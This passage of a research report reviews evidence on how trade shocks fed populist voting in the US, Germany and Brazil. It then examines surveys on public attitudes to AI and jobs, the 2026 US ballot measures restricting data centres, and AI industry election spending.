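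Voters don't seem to have believed that the tariffs made them richer. People in protected areas were no more likely than others to say their household income had risen. In a 2019 national poll, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60% thought American consumers were paying for them. Autor and colleagues infer that voters rewarded Trump for confronting China and trying to defend their jobs.

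They see further support in the places the China shock had hit hardest, where the trade war raised Trump's vote by 1.07 points, compared with 0.46 elsewhere. But these places also received more than twice as much tariff protection. For a given amount of protection, both groups' gains in votes were about the same, so this comparison doesn't show that people hurt by Chinese imports were especially grateful.

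The better evidence is that votes shifted while jobs and reported incomes hardly changed. This suggests that many voters want recognition, meaning a government that openly takes their side. Some may instead have expected the jobs to arrive later, or liked Trump more once his policies favoured their industry. Tariffs can also win votes without preventing a backlash. They give people who want to reverse a change what they are asking for, and the country loses some of its aggregate gain.

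### Which kinds of compensation work best?

There is reasonable evidence that help has to reach people, and soon. American voters reacted less to trade-related job losses where more workers qualified for assistance, and a programme that approves nobody for six years gives people little reason to trust the next promise. Leibenluft argues for better support for everyone who loses a job, partly because it takes time to prove that trade or a particular technology was responsible. Such support would also suit the many workers whose job losses have several causes.

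Visible payments may help too. Trump gained more votes in areas that received more money for farmers, a statistically significant result. But many of these payments went to places that suffered little from retaliation, such as North Dakota and Montana, so the result may show only that people like receiving money from the government.

Local investment makes sense when a closure hurts a whole town, but the United States has barely tried it. A programme for communities harmed by NAFTA took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total. Spain's coal agreement combined local investment with early retirement, retraining and a role for the unions, so it is hard to say how much the investment contributed.

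The case for giving affected workers a part in the negotiations rests mostly on evidence from Spain. That evidence is promising because the Socialists gained votes in the places where they were closing the main employer. But Spain had few coal miners left, so a generous deal cost little, and the miners belonged to unions that could bargain for them. The election also came about six months after the agreement, before most of the promised money had arrived.

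## Why do similar shocks produce a backlash in some places and not in others?

Rich countries all faced the same growth in Chinese exports, but the political reaction differed between countries, between regions and even between voters in the same county. Much seems to depend on whether the change also creates jobs nearby, and on how unions and politicians respond to the losses.

It is more useful to compare places or people that experienced much the same shock but differed in one important respect than to look only at countries that had a backlash, which can't show what caused it. Bekhtiar (2025), who studied Austria, points out that the far right rose while manufacturing declined in practically every European country where the far right matters. But manufacturing also declined in Ireland, where the far right stayed tiny for decades, so the decline alone can't be enough to cause a backlash.

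### Imports and exports in Germany

Germany lost factory jobs to imports from China and Eastern Europe, but it also sold more to those markets as they grew, and overall it gained jobs. The new competition outweighed the new export sales in some counties but not in others.

*The Effect of Trade on Workers and Voters* (Dippel, Gold and colleagues, 2022) found that imports from low-wage countries raised support for nationalist parties between 1987 and 2009, while exports lowered it. The study focused on each county's net exposure, or import growth minus export growth per worker. Like the American studies, it used the trade of other rich countries as an instrument.

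*The Economic Mechanism Behind the Populist Backlash to Globalization* reports that when net exposure rose by one standard deviation, or €1,346 per worker, employment fell by about 3.2% and the far-right vote share rose by 0.12 percentage points. The Institute for New Economic Thinking published the article and helped fund the research.

A county where imports grew by €3,000 per worker and exports by €500 has a net exposure of €2,500. One where imports grew by €1,000 and exports by €4,000 has a net exposure of −€3,000. The gap of €5,500 is about four standard deviations, so the far-right vote should rise by about half a percentage point more in the first county. That is a small difference, but Germany's far-right parties won at most about 3% of the national vote in those years.

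Dippel and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect came through jobs and wages. Changes in the local labour market raised the far-right vote by 0.21 points, so trade's other effects must together have lowered it by 0.09. People may have liked the wider choice of goods, for example, or had more contact with foreigners. If this is right, trade would have reduced support for the far right if it had not led to job losses. But this split is less certain than the total, because the researchers had only one instrument to estimate both how trade affects jobs and how jobs affect votes.

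A survey that followed the same Germans over time suggests that the extra support for extremist fringe parties came from low-skilled manufacturing workers. Skilled workers and people in services did not change their political preferences. In Colantone and Stanig's studies of Britain and Western Europe, by contrast, people in sheltered jobs reacted much like everyone else. Perhaps only the Germans with the most to lose were willing to back the fringe parties available at the time.

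*Instrumental Variables and Causal Mechanisms*, the 2017 version of the study, found an effect on votes only between 1998 and 2009, when German labour markets were less regulated than before. From 2003 to 2005, the government cut unemployment benefits and weakened job protection. INET's article reports that imports then did more to help the far right and exports did more to hurt it. This fits Fetzer's finding that British welfare cuts raised support for UKIP. But the source of the shock had also changed, since the earlier period included the opening of Eastern Europe and the later one included China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

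Japan's manufacturers also benefited from Chinese growth, because they could buy cheaper parts and materials. Japan had no large movement against Chinese imports in the 2000s, but it had few immigrants and one dominant party, so cheaper parts may not be the reason. Sanseitō, a nationalist party with the slogan "Japanese First", made large gains in the upper house election of July 2025, long after the surge in Chinese exports.

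### What happened when Brazil's unions shrank

Between 1990 and 1995, Brazil cut its average import tariff from 30.5% to 12.8%. Regions whose industries lost the most protection also lost formal jobs. Ogeda, Ornelas and Soares (2025), in *Labor Unions and the Electoral Consequences of Trade Liberalization*, found that these regions moved away from the left, relative to other regions, and did not move back. This happened even though a right-wing president, Fernando Collor, began the reform and the left had traditionally favoured protection.

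In the 2021 version of the paper, Ogeda and colleagues compare 484 regions across the seven presidential elections from 1994 to 2018, with the 1989 election as the baseline. Where the tariff cuts were one standard deviation larger, the left's vote share ended up about four percentage points lower. The votes went mainly to the centre and the traditional right, with no clear effect on the far right. The left-wing Workers' Party won four presidential elections in a row from 2002, so for much of this time the left grew more slowly in these regions rather than shrinking.

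Ogeda and colleagues think the tariff cuts weakened the unions that had mobilised voters for the left. Until 2017, formal workers in any occupation with a local union owed it one day's pay a year, whether or not they were members. A union covering 10,000 workers who earned $20 a day would receive $200,000 a year. If 3,000 of them lost their formal jobs, the union would lose $60,000 of that and could afford fewer organisers and less campaigning.

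The number of unions, their staff and their membership all fell in the harder-hit regions relative to others, and earlier trends don't explain the difference. Tariff cuts one standard deviation larger reduced the share of working-age people in unions by 38% of the typical region's 1989 level. The left's vote losses were also mainly among parties with links to unions, and were statistically significant only in regions that had unions before the reform.

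This makes it likely that weaker unions played a part, but it doesn't show how large a part. The tariff cuts also affected public services and other things that influence votes, so Ogeda and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the unions. They also couldn't check how these regions had voted in earlier presidential elections, because Brazil held no direct ones between 1960 and 1989. Some of the result reflects a contrast between farming and industrial areas. When they left out the more agricultural half of the regions, the estimate fell by about 30% and was only marginally significant.

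If they are right, a shock can weaken the organisations that would have led the backlash against it.

Unions may also influence whether people move to the right or the left. Many Midwestern towns that lost their factories moved to the right, but Ternullo (2024), in *What We Get Wrong About White Workers*, argues that long traditions of labour militancy can explain why some did not. But towns with militant unions probably differed from others in many ways, including how they voted before the factories closed.

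### White and Black voters in the same county

In *Gone For Good*, Baccini and Weymouth (2021) studied how manufacturing layoffs between 2012 and 2015 affected the 2016 presidential election. Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate, lost more support in counties where more white workers were laid off, and less in counties where more non-white workers were laid off.

The county results show the race of the workers who lost their jobs but not of the voters, so Baccini and Weymouth also used a survey of about 63,600 people. For each additional layoff per 100 workers, the gap between Black and white respondents in support for Clinton was 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points wider, depending on the controls used. They found no reliable link between layoffs and the gap between white respondents and Hispanic or Asian respondents. Because they compared people within the same county, these figures show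 how far apart the groups were, but not how much each group's support had shifted.

Black workers had not escaped the layoffs. They held 9.9% of manufacturing jobs and suffered 12.8% of the losses.

The instrument is a weak point of Baccini and Weymouth's study. They predicted each county's layoffs from its share of manufacturing jobs and the layoff rate in the rest of the country. That rate is nearly the same for every county, so the prediction mostly reflects the county's manufacturing share. Anything else that divided voters in manufacturing areas in 2016 could affect the results, although the study controls for unemployment, education and several other differences.

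Baccini and Weymouth argue that some white voters saw the layoffs as a threat to their group's position. In a smaller survey, white respondents in hard-hit districts were gloomier than their non-white neighbours about the national economy and the average person's chances of getting ahead, but not about their own finances. This fits their argument, but it also fits ordinary concern about the country. Baccini and Weymouth also suggest that the Trump campaign's appeals to white grievance in declining industrial areas attracted white voters and repelled Black ones, in which case the layoffs alone don't explain the split.

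### Who names a culprit

People who lose their jobs may not know whom to blame or what would help. Rodrik therefore separates the demand for populism from its supply. Economic losses can create the demand, while leaders and parties provide the supply by explaining what went wrong, who caused it and what to do about it.

*Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?* (2021) describes four ways in which globalization can lead to populism. On the demand side, losses can make voters want redistribution and turn against elites, or can deepen existing cultural divisions. On the supply side, politicians can adopt more populist programmes or stir up cultural conflict to distract voters from the economy. Researchers have studied voters much more than politicians, and they have studied the deliberate use of cultural conflict least of all.

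Germany shows what can happen when a new party appears. According to INET's article, each percentage point that far-right parties gained from import competition in 2009 became two additional points for the AfD in 2017. An analysis by BST Europe found that the AfD did better in districts with more import competition, while the Social Democrats did worse. Import competition no longer had a significant effect on the vote for older far-right parties such as the NPD. The AfD may have given people with similar complaints a more acceptable party to vote for. But large numbers of refugees also arrived in Germany in 2015, so the new party may not fully explain the change.

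Rodrik also tries to explain why anger over globalization fed left-wing populism in much of Latin America and right-wing populism in much of Europe. In his account, a populist can set ordinary people against the rich or the majority against foreigners and minorities, and which is easier depends on how people encounter globalization. Latin Americans encountered it as sudden trade opening, financial crises, IMF programmes and foreign companies moving into mines and utilities, which made big business and its allies obvious targets. Many Europeans encountered it as immigration and EU rules.

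In his figures, the combined vote share of populist parties in European countries that had ever had one rose from under 5% in the late 1980s to more than 20% in 2011–2015, and right-wing parties accounted for the entire increase. In Latin America, up to 2015, left-wing populists won between 15% and 30% of the vote, and right-wing populists won very little.

Greece and Spain were exceptions within Europe, but they fit Rodrik's explanation. After they adopted the euro, foreign money poured in and then suddenly stopped, and unemployment soared. European institutions and the IMF pressed for spending cuts, and both countries produced large left-wing populist parties, Syriza and Podemos. Spain also had fewer immigrants whom a politician could portray as culturally alien. A third of Spain's immigrants came from Latin America, compared with 2% of France's, while 41% of France's came from mainly Muslim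 countries. The United States had both kinds of shock, and in 2016 a left-wing populist, Bernie Sanders, and a right-wing populist, Donald Trump, both ran for president.

Later elections fit Rodrik's pattern less well. In November 2019, the radical-right party Vox won 15% of the Spanish vote, more than Podemos and its allies. Brazil elected the right-wing populist Jair Bolsonaro in 2018, and Argentina elected Javier Milei in 2023. Milei attacked the political elite but promised freer markets, so he fits neither of Rodrik's types neatly.

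Rodrik's account could explain these results if voters' concerns had changed, for instance if they had come to care more about immigration or crime than about banks. But researchers would need to measure those concerns before an election, because otherwise the account could be made to fit any result afterwards. The account also doesn't easily explain why the Brazilian regions most exposed to trade opening moved away from the left.

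### Which conditions have the best evidence?

A study can show that a shock changed votes without showing why it changed them more in some places than in others. Brazil's tariff cuts, for example, followed a pattern of protection set decades earlier, which makes them close to a natural experiment. But unions were not randomly assigned to regions, and the regions that already had them may have differed in other ways.

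The effect of geographic concentration is also hard to isolate. *Populism in Place*, by Broz, Frieden and Weymouth, links the backlash to the decline of whole communities after manufacturing jobs disappeared. To separate the effect of concentration from that of the job losses themselves, researchers would have to compare, say, 10,000 layoffs in one area with 10,000 similar layoffs scattered across a country.

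The table calls evidence causal only where researchers used an instrument or a randomised experiment to isolate the effect it describes.

| Condition | Supporting comparison | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Threshing machines that quickly took away winter work, and the slow disappearance of telephone operators (Caprettini and Voth) | Suggestive and mixed, since Poland's rapid reforms lasted |
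| Geographic concentration | Declining industrial communities and more prosperous places (Broz and colleagues) | Suggestive |
| New jobs nearby | German counties that gained exports and those that faced more imports (Dippel and colleagues) | Causal for the effect of trade on votes, less certain for the part that jobs played |
| An identifiable culprit | Americans who read about layoffs caused by foreign-made technology and by American-made technology (Chaudoin and Mangini) | Causal for a small difference in the policies people preferred, suggestive for votes |
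| Organised representation | Brazilian regions with and without unions before the tariff cuts (Ogeda and colleagues) | Suggestive |
| Trust in government | Skilled people's support for privatization in well-governed and badly governed post-communist countries (Denisova and colleagues) | Suggestive and indirect, since the comparison uses the quality of government rather than trust in it |

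## What do people expect from AI, and what do they want done?

Researchers could study how voters reacted to Chinese imports after factories had closed, but with AI they mostly have to ask people what they expect. In surveys in rich countries, most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and most want politicians to intervene. They tend to prefer retraining and regulation to larger benefits. But several of the best experiments date from 2023 and 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now.

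### Expectations about jobs

Only 7% of Americans think AI will increase the number of jobs, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That share had hardly changed since autumn 2025. Axios also cites a Bentley-Gallup survey in which 79% of Americans did not trust companies to use AI responsibly. More than 70% think AI is developing "too fast", according to the Financial Times' *The coming rise of anti-AI populism*.

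The answers depend on how and where pollsters ask. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They asked how AI would change the number of jobs over the next five years. About 66% expected a fall, but 24% expected a rise, more than three times the share in the American poll. The two surveys covered different sets of countries at different times, so the gap doesn't show that people have become gloomier.

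On average, American workers think they have a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026). That is close to workers' actual risk of losing a job for any reason over a similar period, so either these workers are too pessimistic or they expect layoffs to become far more common.

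Opinion also varies by region. GZERO Media's *welcome to the new digital divide* cites Ipsos polling in which people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, while North Americans were far more likely to say AI made them nervous. In a separate survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration.

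### Prices matter at least as much as jobs

People may judge AI by its effect on prices as well as jobs. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents see scenarios that differ in several ways at once and researchers estimate how much each difference affects their answers. They surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023.

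The team described the scenarios in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for Foreign Affairs. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated 25% of factory jobs and created 25% more jobs in data science. In another, prices and factory jobs stayed the same but 25% of customer service jobs disappeared. The team wrote 81 scenarios and showed each person four, either all about AI or all about offshoring.

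Respondents were at least as sensitive to changes in prices as to changes in jobs. Suppose 50% of people support a change that affects neither prices nor jobs. If a price cut raises support to 62% and new jobs raise it to 58%, people are more sensitive to the price cut.

This result depends partly on the size of the changes in the scenarios, and few real technologies halve the price of a phone overnight. The survey also told people how much prices would fall. Outside a survey, a shopper who saves a few dollars may never connect the saving with AI, while a worker whose employer replaces her with a chatbot will notice at once. Lower prices may therefore increase support for AI less in practice than they did in the experiment.

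Lower prices may also change people's view of a company more than they change what people want from the government. In an earlier study of automation in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, Magistro, Borwein, Lee-Whiting and two co-authors found that information about prices affected how fair people thought a firm's decision to automate was, but had much less effect on the policies they preferred.

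Respondents preferred AI to offshoring overall, according to *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, a 2024 post by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues. Americans in earlier experiments similarly reacted less strongly to automation than to offshoring. The preference for AI was strongest among Democrats. Support for AI fell when a scenario linked it to job losses, but Democrats were still generally positive, while Republicans were more sceptical.

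### Four views of what AI will do

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2023 survey to study how people think AI affects the economy. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, read about a company that had adopted generative AI, and answered eight questions about what would happen to its profits, products, prices and workers. The researchers then looked for groups of people who tended to give the same combination of answers, and settled on four.

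| Group | Share of respondents | What they tended to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Higher profits, but worse products, higher prices, lower wages and less hiring |
| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers who are better at their jobs, better products and higher profits, but also higher prices and less hiring |
| Uncertains | 17% | Didn't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | Little change |

Even Complementers tended to expect higher prices and less hiring, so neither of the two largest groups expected the price cuts that mattered so much in the team's other experiment.

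Respondents could choose up to three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular in every group. Compared with Complementers, Substituters were more likely to choose policies meant to prevent or delay job losses, such as taxing AI, regulating it or reducing immigration. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining. They were also more likely to favour restricting trade, which doesn't fit this pattern.

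Borwein and colleagues conclude that people who see AI as a threat (Substituters) favour delaying job losses over helping workers adapt. This describes how Substituters differ from Complementers, not what Substituters want most, since retraining was still one of Substituters' two most popular choices.

In the United States, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. In Canada, they were more likely to have voted for the left-wing, union-aligned New Democratic Party in 2021. Fear of AI could therefore help the left or the right, depending on which party takes it up. The link may also exist because people take their views of new technology from their party.

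American opinion may have changed since the survey, because the Trump administration has formed a close alliance with the largest AI companies. Republican voters who see AI as a threat could follow their party or pressure it to change course. In *Mapping the Mindsets* (June 2026), Magistro announced a two-year project to track how these beliefs change.

Politicians who assume that voters think as they do may misjudge what voters believe. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and reports systematic differences in how the two groups expect AI to affect companies, consumers and workers.

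### Regulation and retraining before benefits

In the 2023 survey, respondents also rated policies from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support) after reading the scenarios about AI or offshoring. Retraining had the highest average rating, about 4, followed by regulation and then social spending. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2.

Republicans preferred immigration limits over retraining, according to figures in a Foreign Affairs article by a Northeastern University team. They gave immigration limits an average rating of 4.0 and trade restrictions 3.5, about the same as retraining. But both the article and the university's *Americans and Canadians agree* describe retraining as the top choice regardless of party.

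Support for regulation extends well beyond North America. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to what extent they agreed or disagreed that AI requires regulation. The average answer was well above the midpoint in all seven countries.

Questions like this tend to overstate support, because some people agree with almost any statement and this one mentions no drawbacks. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also had respondents choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. They chose proposals that put public safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the gap between government and company control, or between international and national rules.

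People in all seven countries leaned towards safety, although the result for China could be due to chance. For proposals about AI at work, respondents had no clear preference between government regulation and company self-regulation.

Support for regulation did not differ reliably by occupation or political ideology. This suggests that people are thinking about more than the risk to their own jobs. Voters in regions hurt by Chinese imports seem to have done the same. But broad occupational categories are a crude measure of exposure to AI.

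Workers also want a say in how they use AI, which unemployment benefits would not give them. In May 2026, Lünich, Keller and colleagues, in *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Shaping the Use of AI in the Workplace*, had about 2,800 German employees compare AI systems. The employees cared most about being able to decide for themselves when to use the system, and they clearly rejected compulsory use.

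Seeing AI do their own work seems to make people want restrictions. In *What If You See It?* (2025), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig showed workers a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the video raised support for restrictions, such as regulating AI or taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

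Workers may prefer restrictions on AI to benefits, because restrictions might save their jobs and benefits come only after they lose them. Others may not want redistribution because they expect AI to make them richer. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that workers highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and prospects. In its Western European data, people in more exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution and more likely to support the mainstream right. But many of these people have well-paid office jobs and may have opposed redistribution before AI arrived.

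People don't always prefer restrictions to other policies. In Chaudoin and Mangini's experiment on layoffs, unemployment benefits were more popular than limits on automation. Their question was about people who had already lost their jobs, whereas Anelli and his co-authors showed people a threat to jobs they still held.

### Political messages and petitions

Battiston and colleagues tested whether politicians could mobilise people worried about AI. Each respondent read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

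Respondents then answered "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" and could say they were willing to sign one of three petitions, which matched the statements. Among those who had read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows by how many percentage points each statement changed these shares.

| Statement | Want intervention | Willing to sign, all countries | Willing to sign, US | Willing to sign, Germany | Willing to sign, Italy |
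|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −5.1 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −5.1 | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention but had no statistically significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition. The other two statements reduced that willingness. Within individual countries, the declines were statistically significant only in the United States, although the differences between countries could be due to chance. The survey ended the day before the 2024 presidential election, when Americans may have been tired of political messages.

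All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, so fear of AI can't fully explain the increase. Just thinking about the subject may have been enough to cause it. People who read the pessimistic statement supported taxing robots more than those who read the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues argue that these results help explain why parties have said little about AI. A politician who raises the issue might persuade voters without getting them to do anything. This is plausible for late 2024, but one short statement by an invented politician is a weak test of what a campaign could do, because a real party can repeat its message for months and link it to a local layoff. When the researchers re-surveyed some of the participants about two months later, the statements no longer had any effect on their policy preferences.

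Among people over 65, however, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 percentage points. The study examined many subgroups, so this could be a chance result. If it is real, it matters because older people vote at high rates.

### From opinions to votes

Surveys are good at showing which policies people prefer and, if they include an experiment, what changes their minds, but they are much worse at predicting what people will do. In Battiston and colleagues' study, about 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3%, or one in 14 of those who had said they would, signed when they received a link at the end of the survey.

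People who want AI regulated may care more about other issues. McGuire, in an article also called *The Coming AI Backlash*, notes that AI is deeply unpopular but did not appear in Gallup's latest tracking poll of the issues that matter most to Americans. But AI ranked above immigration in the survey reported by GZERO Media. That result comes from several countries and concerns the next five years, so both findings can be right. People may expect AI to become a serious problem without basing their next vote on it.

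A candidate can lose votes by supporting a popular policy. Suppose 70 of 100 voters want limits on AI and 30 don't. Only three of the 70 care enough to change their vote over the issue, but five of the 30 do, perhaps because they work in the industry. A candidate who promises limits then gains three votes and loses five.

Anxiety about AI could also lead people to withdraw from politics. Researchers in Munich and Vienna found that people who see AI as replacing human labour become less satisfied with democracy and participate less in debates about technology, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*. Election results might not reflect the dissatisfaction that surveys would record.

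Surveys can also underestimate a coming backlash. Votes for protectionist parties grew while opinion on trade changed little. Similarly, the 64% who wanted politicians to intervene on AI in 2024 could change an election without becoming any more worried, if a party persuaded some of them to vote on the issue.

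## Has a political backlash against AI begun?

In 2026, American voters banned or blocked data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, in more than 20 places. Those votes count as a political backlash because they were attempts to stop a change, not just complaints about it. The evidence of a backlash against AI itself is weaker. Few people seem to have chosen a candidate because of AI, Congress has passed no ban, and in most national parliaments, the parties that discuss AI in connection with work mainly want to speed up its adoption.

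### The votes on data centres

In the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres. The side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. They rejected 13 that favoured data centres, including four that would have rezoned land for them in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 40 results were advisory.

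The margins were wide. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) uses a longer list of 47 measures for the same day and finds that the restrictive side won 46, with a median vote of about 77%. In Wilmington, about 80% voted against the rezoning even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. About three-quarters of the 430 people who voted there rejected a rule that would have required a public hearing and an independent review for large industrial projects. The rule didn't mention data centres, so some people may have been voting against extra procedure.

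Voters had decided six similar measures earlier in the year, all against data centres. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists four more for December, in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

Only about 260,000 people voted on the November measures, and some lived in towns that might be unusually hostile to data centres because a company wanted to build there or residents had gathered signatures to force a vote. But the restrictive side won 73% of all the votes, close to the 76% of voters nationwide who told NBC News' exit poll that they opposed a data centre in their community, so other towns would probably have voted much the same way. Gallup had found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

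### Why AI still came last

In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills (2026) attributes both findings to Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

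Both results can be right, because a ballot measure lets people vote on data centres alone. In a race for Congress, the same voters had to weigh data centres against the cost of living, the war in Iran and everything else that separates the parties. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates.

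Poll results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Lundry compares several polls, including one by TrueDot.ai that OpenAI paid for. TrueDot asked a random half of the voters in its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes.

| Poll | Question about data centres or AI | Share |
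|---|---|---|
| NBC News | A crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | A crucial factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot, first half | Influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half | Influenced the vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| TrueDot | The most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | What drove the vote | 1% |

People often call every issue important when a poll lets them. In the NBC poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% said the same of the cost of living, so the 56% figure is less impressive than it seems alone. Data centres were probably one reason among several for about a third of voters, and the main reason for very few.

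Newly elected Democratic governors in Georgia, Ohio and Texas had promised moratoria on new data centres, according to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won Ohio's Senate seat by about five points after his advertisements called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". But Democrats did well almost everywhere and won control of Congress, so it is hard to say whether data centres decided any race.

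Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The article suggests that Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have used these advertisements mainly in difficult races.

### Electricity bills or fear of AI?

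If people oppose data centres because of noise and electricity bills, the votes were against a type of building rather than against AI. Lundry leans towards this view. He argues that voters were angry about the cost of living and that a data centre was the one part of it they could vote against.

When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the power grid, 15% harms from AI and 13% water use. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texan voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. Voters also complain about the land data centres take up and the noise of their cooling systems and generators, as Trapnell (2026) notes in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

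Opposition to data centres also rises as they get closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Someone who feared AI would have almost as much reason to oppose a data centre in Texas as one nearby, because both could run the same software. Many of the 65% therefore seem to object mainly to the location, although a large minority oppose data centres anywhere.

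Voters probably reacted to what a measure would do rather than to the words "data center" in the ballot text. In Lundry's figures, the restrictive side averaged 76% where the text used those words and 64% in the nine measures where it didn't. But five of those nine were rules about procedure, which averaged 51%, so the other four must have averaged about 80%.

Other evidence points to a wider unease. People in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some feared they would expand surveillance. Telling them that data centres also support GPS and Netflix didn't help much, because those services already worked. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks anxiety about AI affects how people see the buildings. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centres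 themselves.

Americans have also grown more worried about AI's effect on the environment. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% were extremely or very concerned, up from 41% a year earlier.

Bills, water and land are the best-supported reasons for the local votes. Some of the 15% who named harms from AI may have been thinking of jobs, and fear for jobs may make people less willing to accept a data centre's other effects, but few people give it as their main objection. The poll is not ideal evidence here because an AI company paid for it. A better test would compare people's views of a data centre and a factory that used the same amount of land, water and power.

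The local votes also fit the old pattern of concentrated losses and scattered gains. People near a data centre put up with the noise and may pay more for electricity, while its users live all over the world. Property taxes could compensate the neighbours, but in Ashville, Ohio, about 80% of voters still rejected their village's deal for two data centres and a gas plant.

### Proposed bans and moratoria

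Some members of Congress have proposed national limits on AI development. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. Sanders had warned in October 2025 that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. Neither bill had become law by early December.

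Both bills fit the usual definition of backlash, since they are demands to stop a change. But support for a ban on superintelligence may come from fear that people will lose control of AI, which has little to do with who gains or loses income. Chinese imports and factory robots raised no such fear, so comparisons with them can't explain all the opposition to AI.

Three other proposals would let the federal government block dangerous models while most AI development continued, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of them is law either, and they are closer to ordinary safety regulation than to a backlash.

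### What the AI industry's money bought

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't coordinate with candidates. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

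Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation.

The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

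In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, but Republicans did badly in general. Overall win rates don't help either, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

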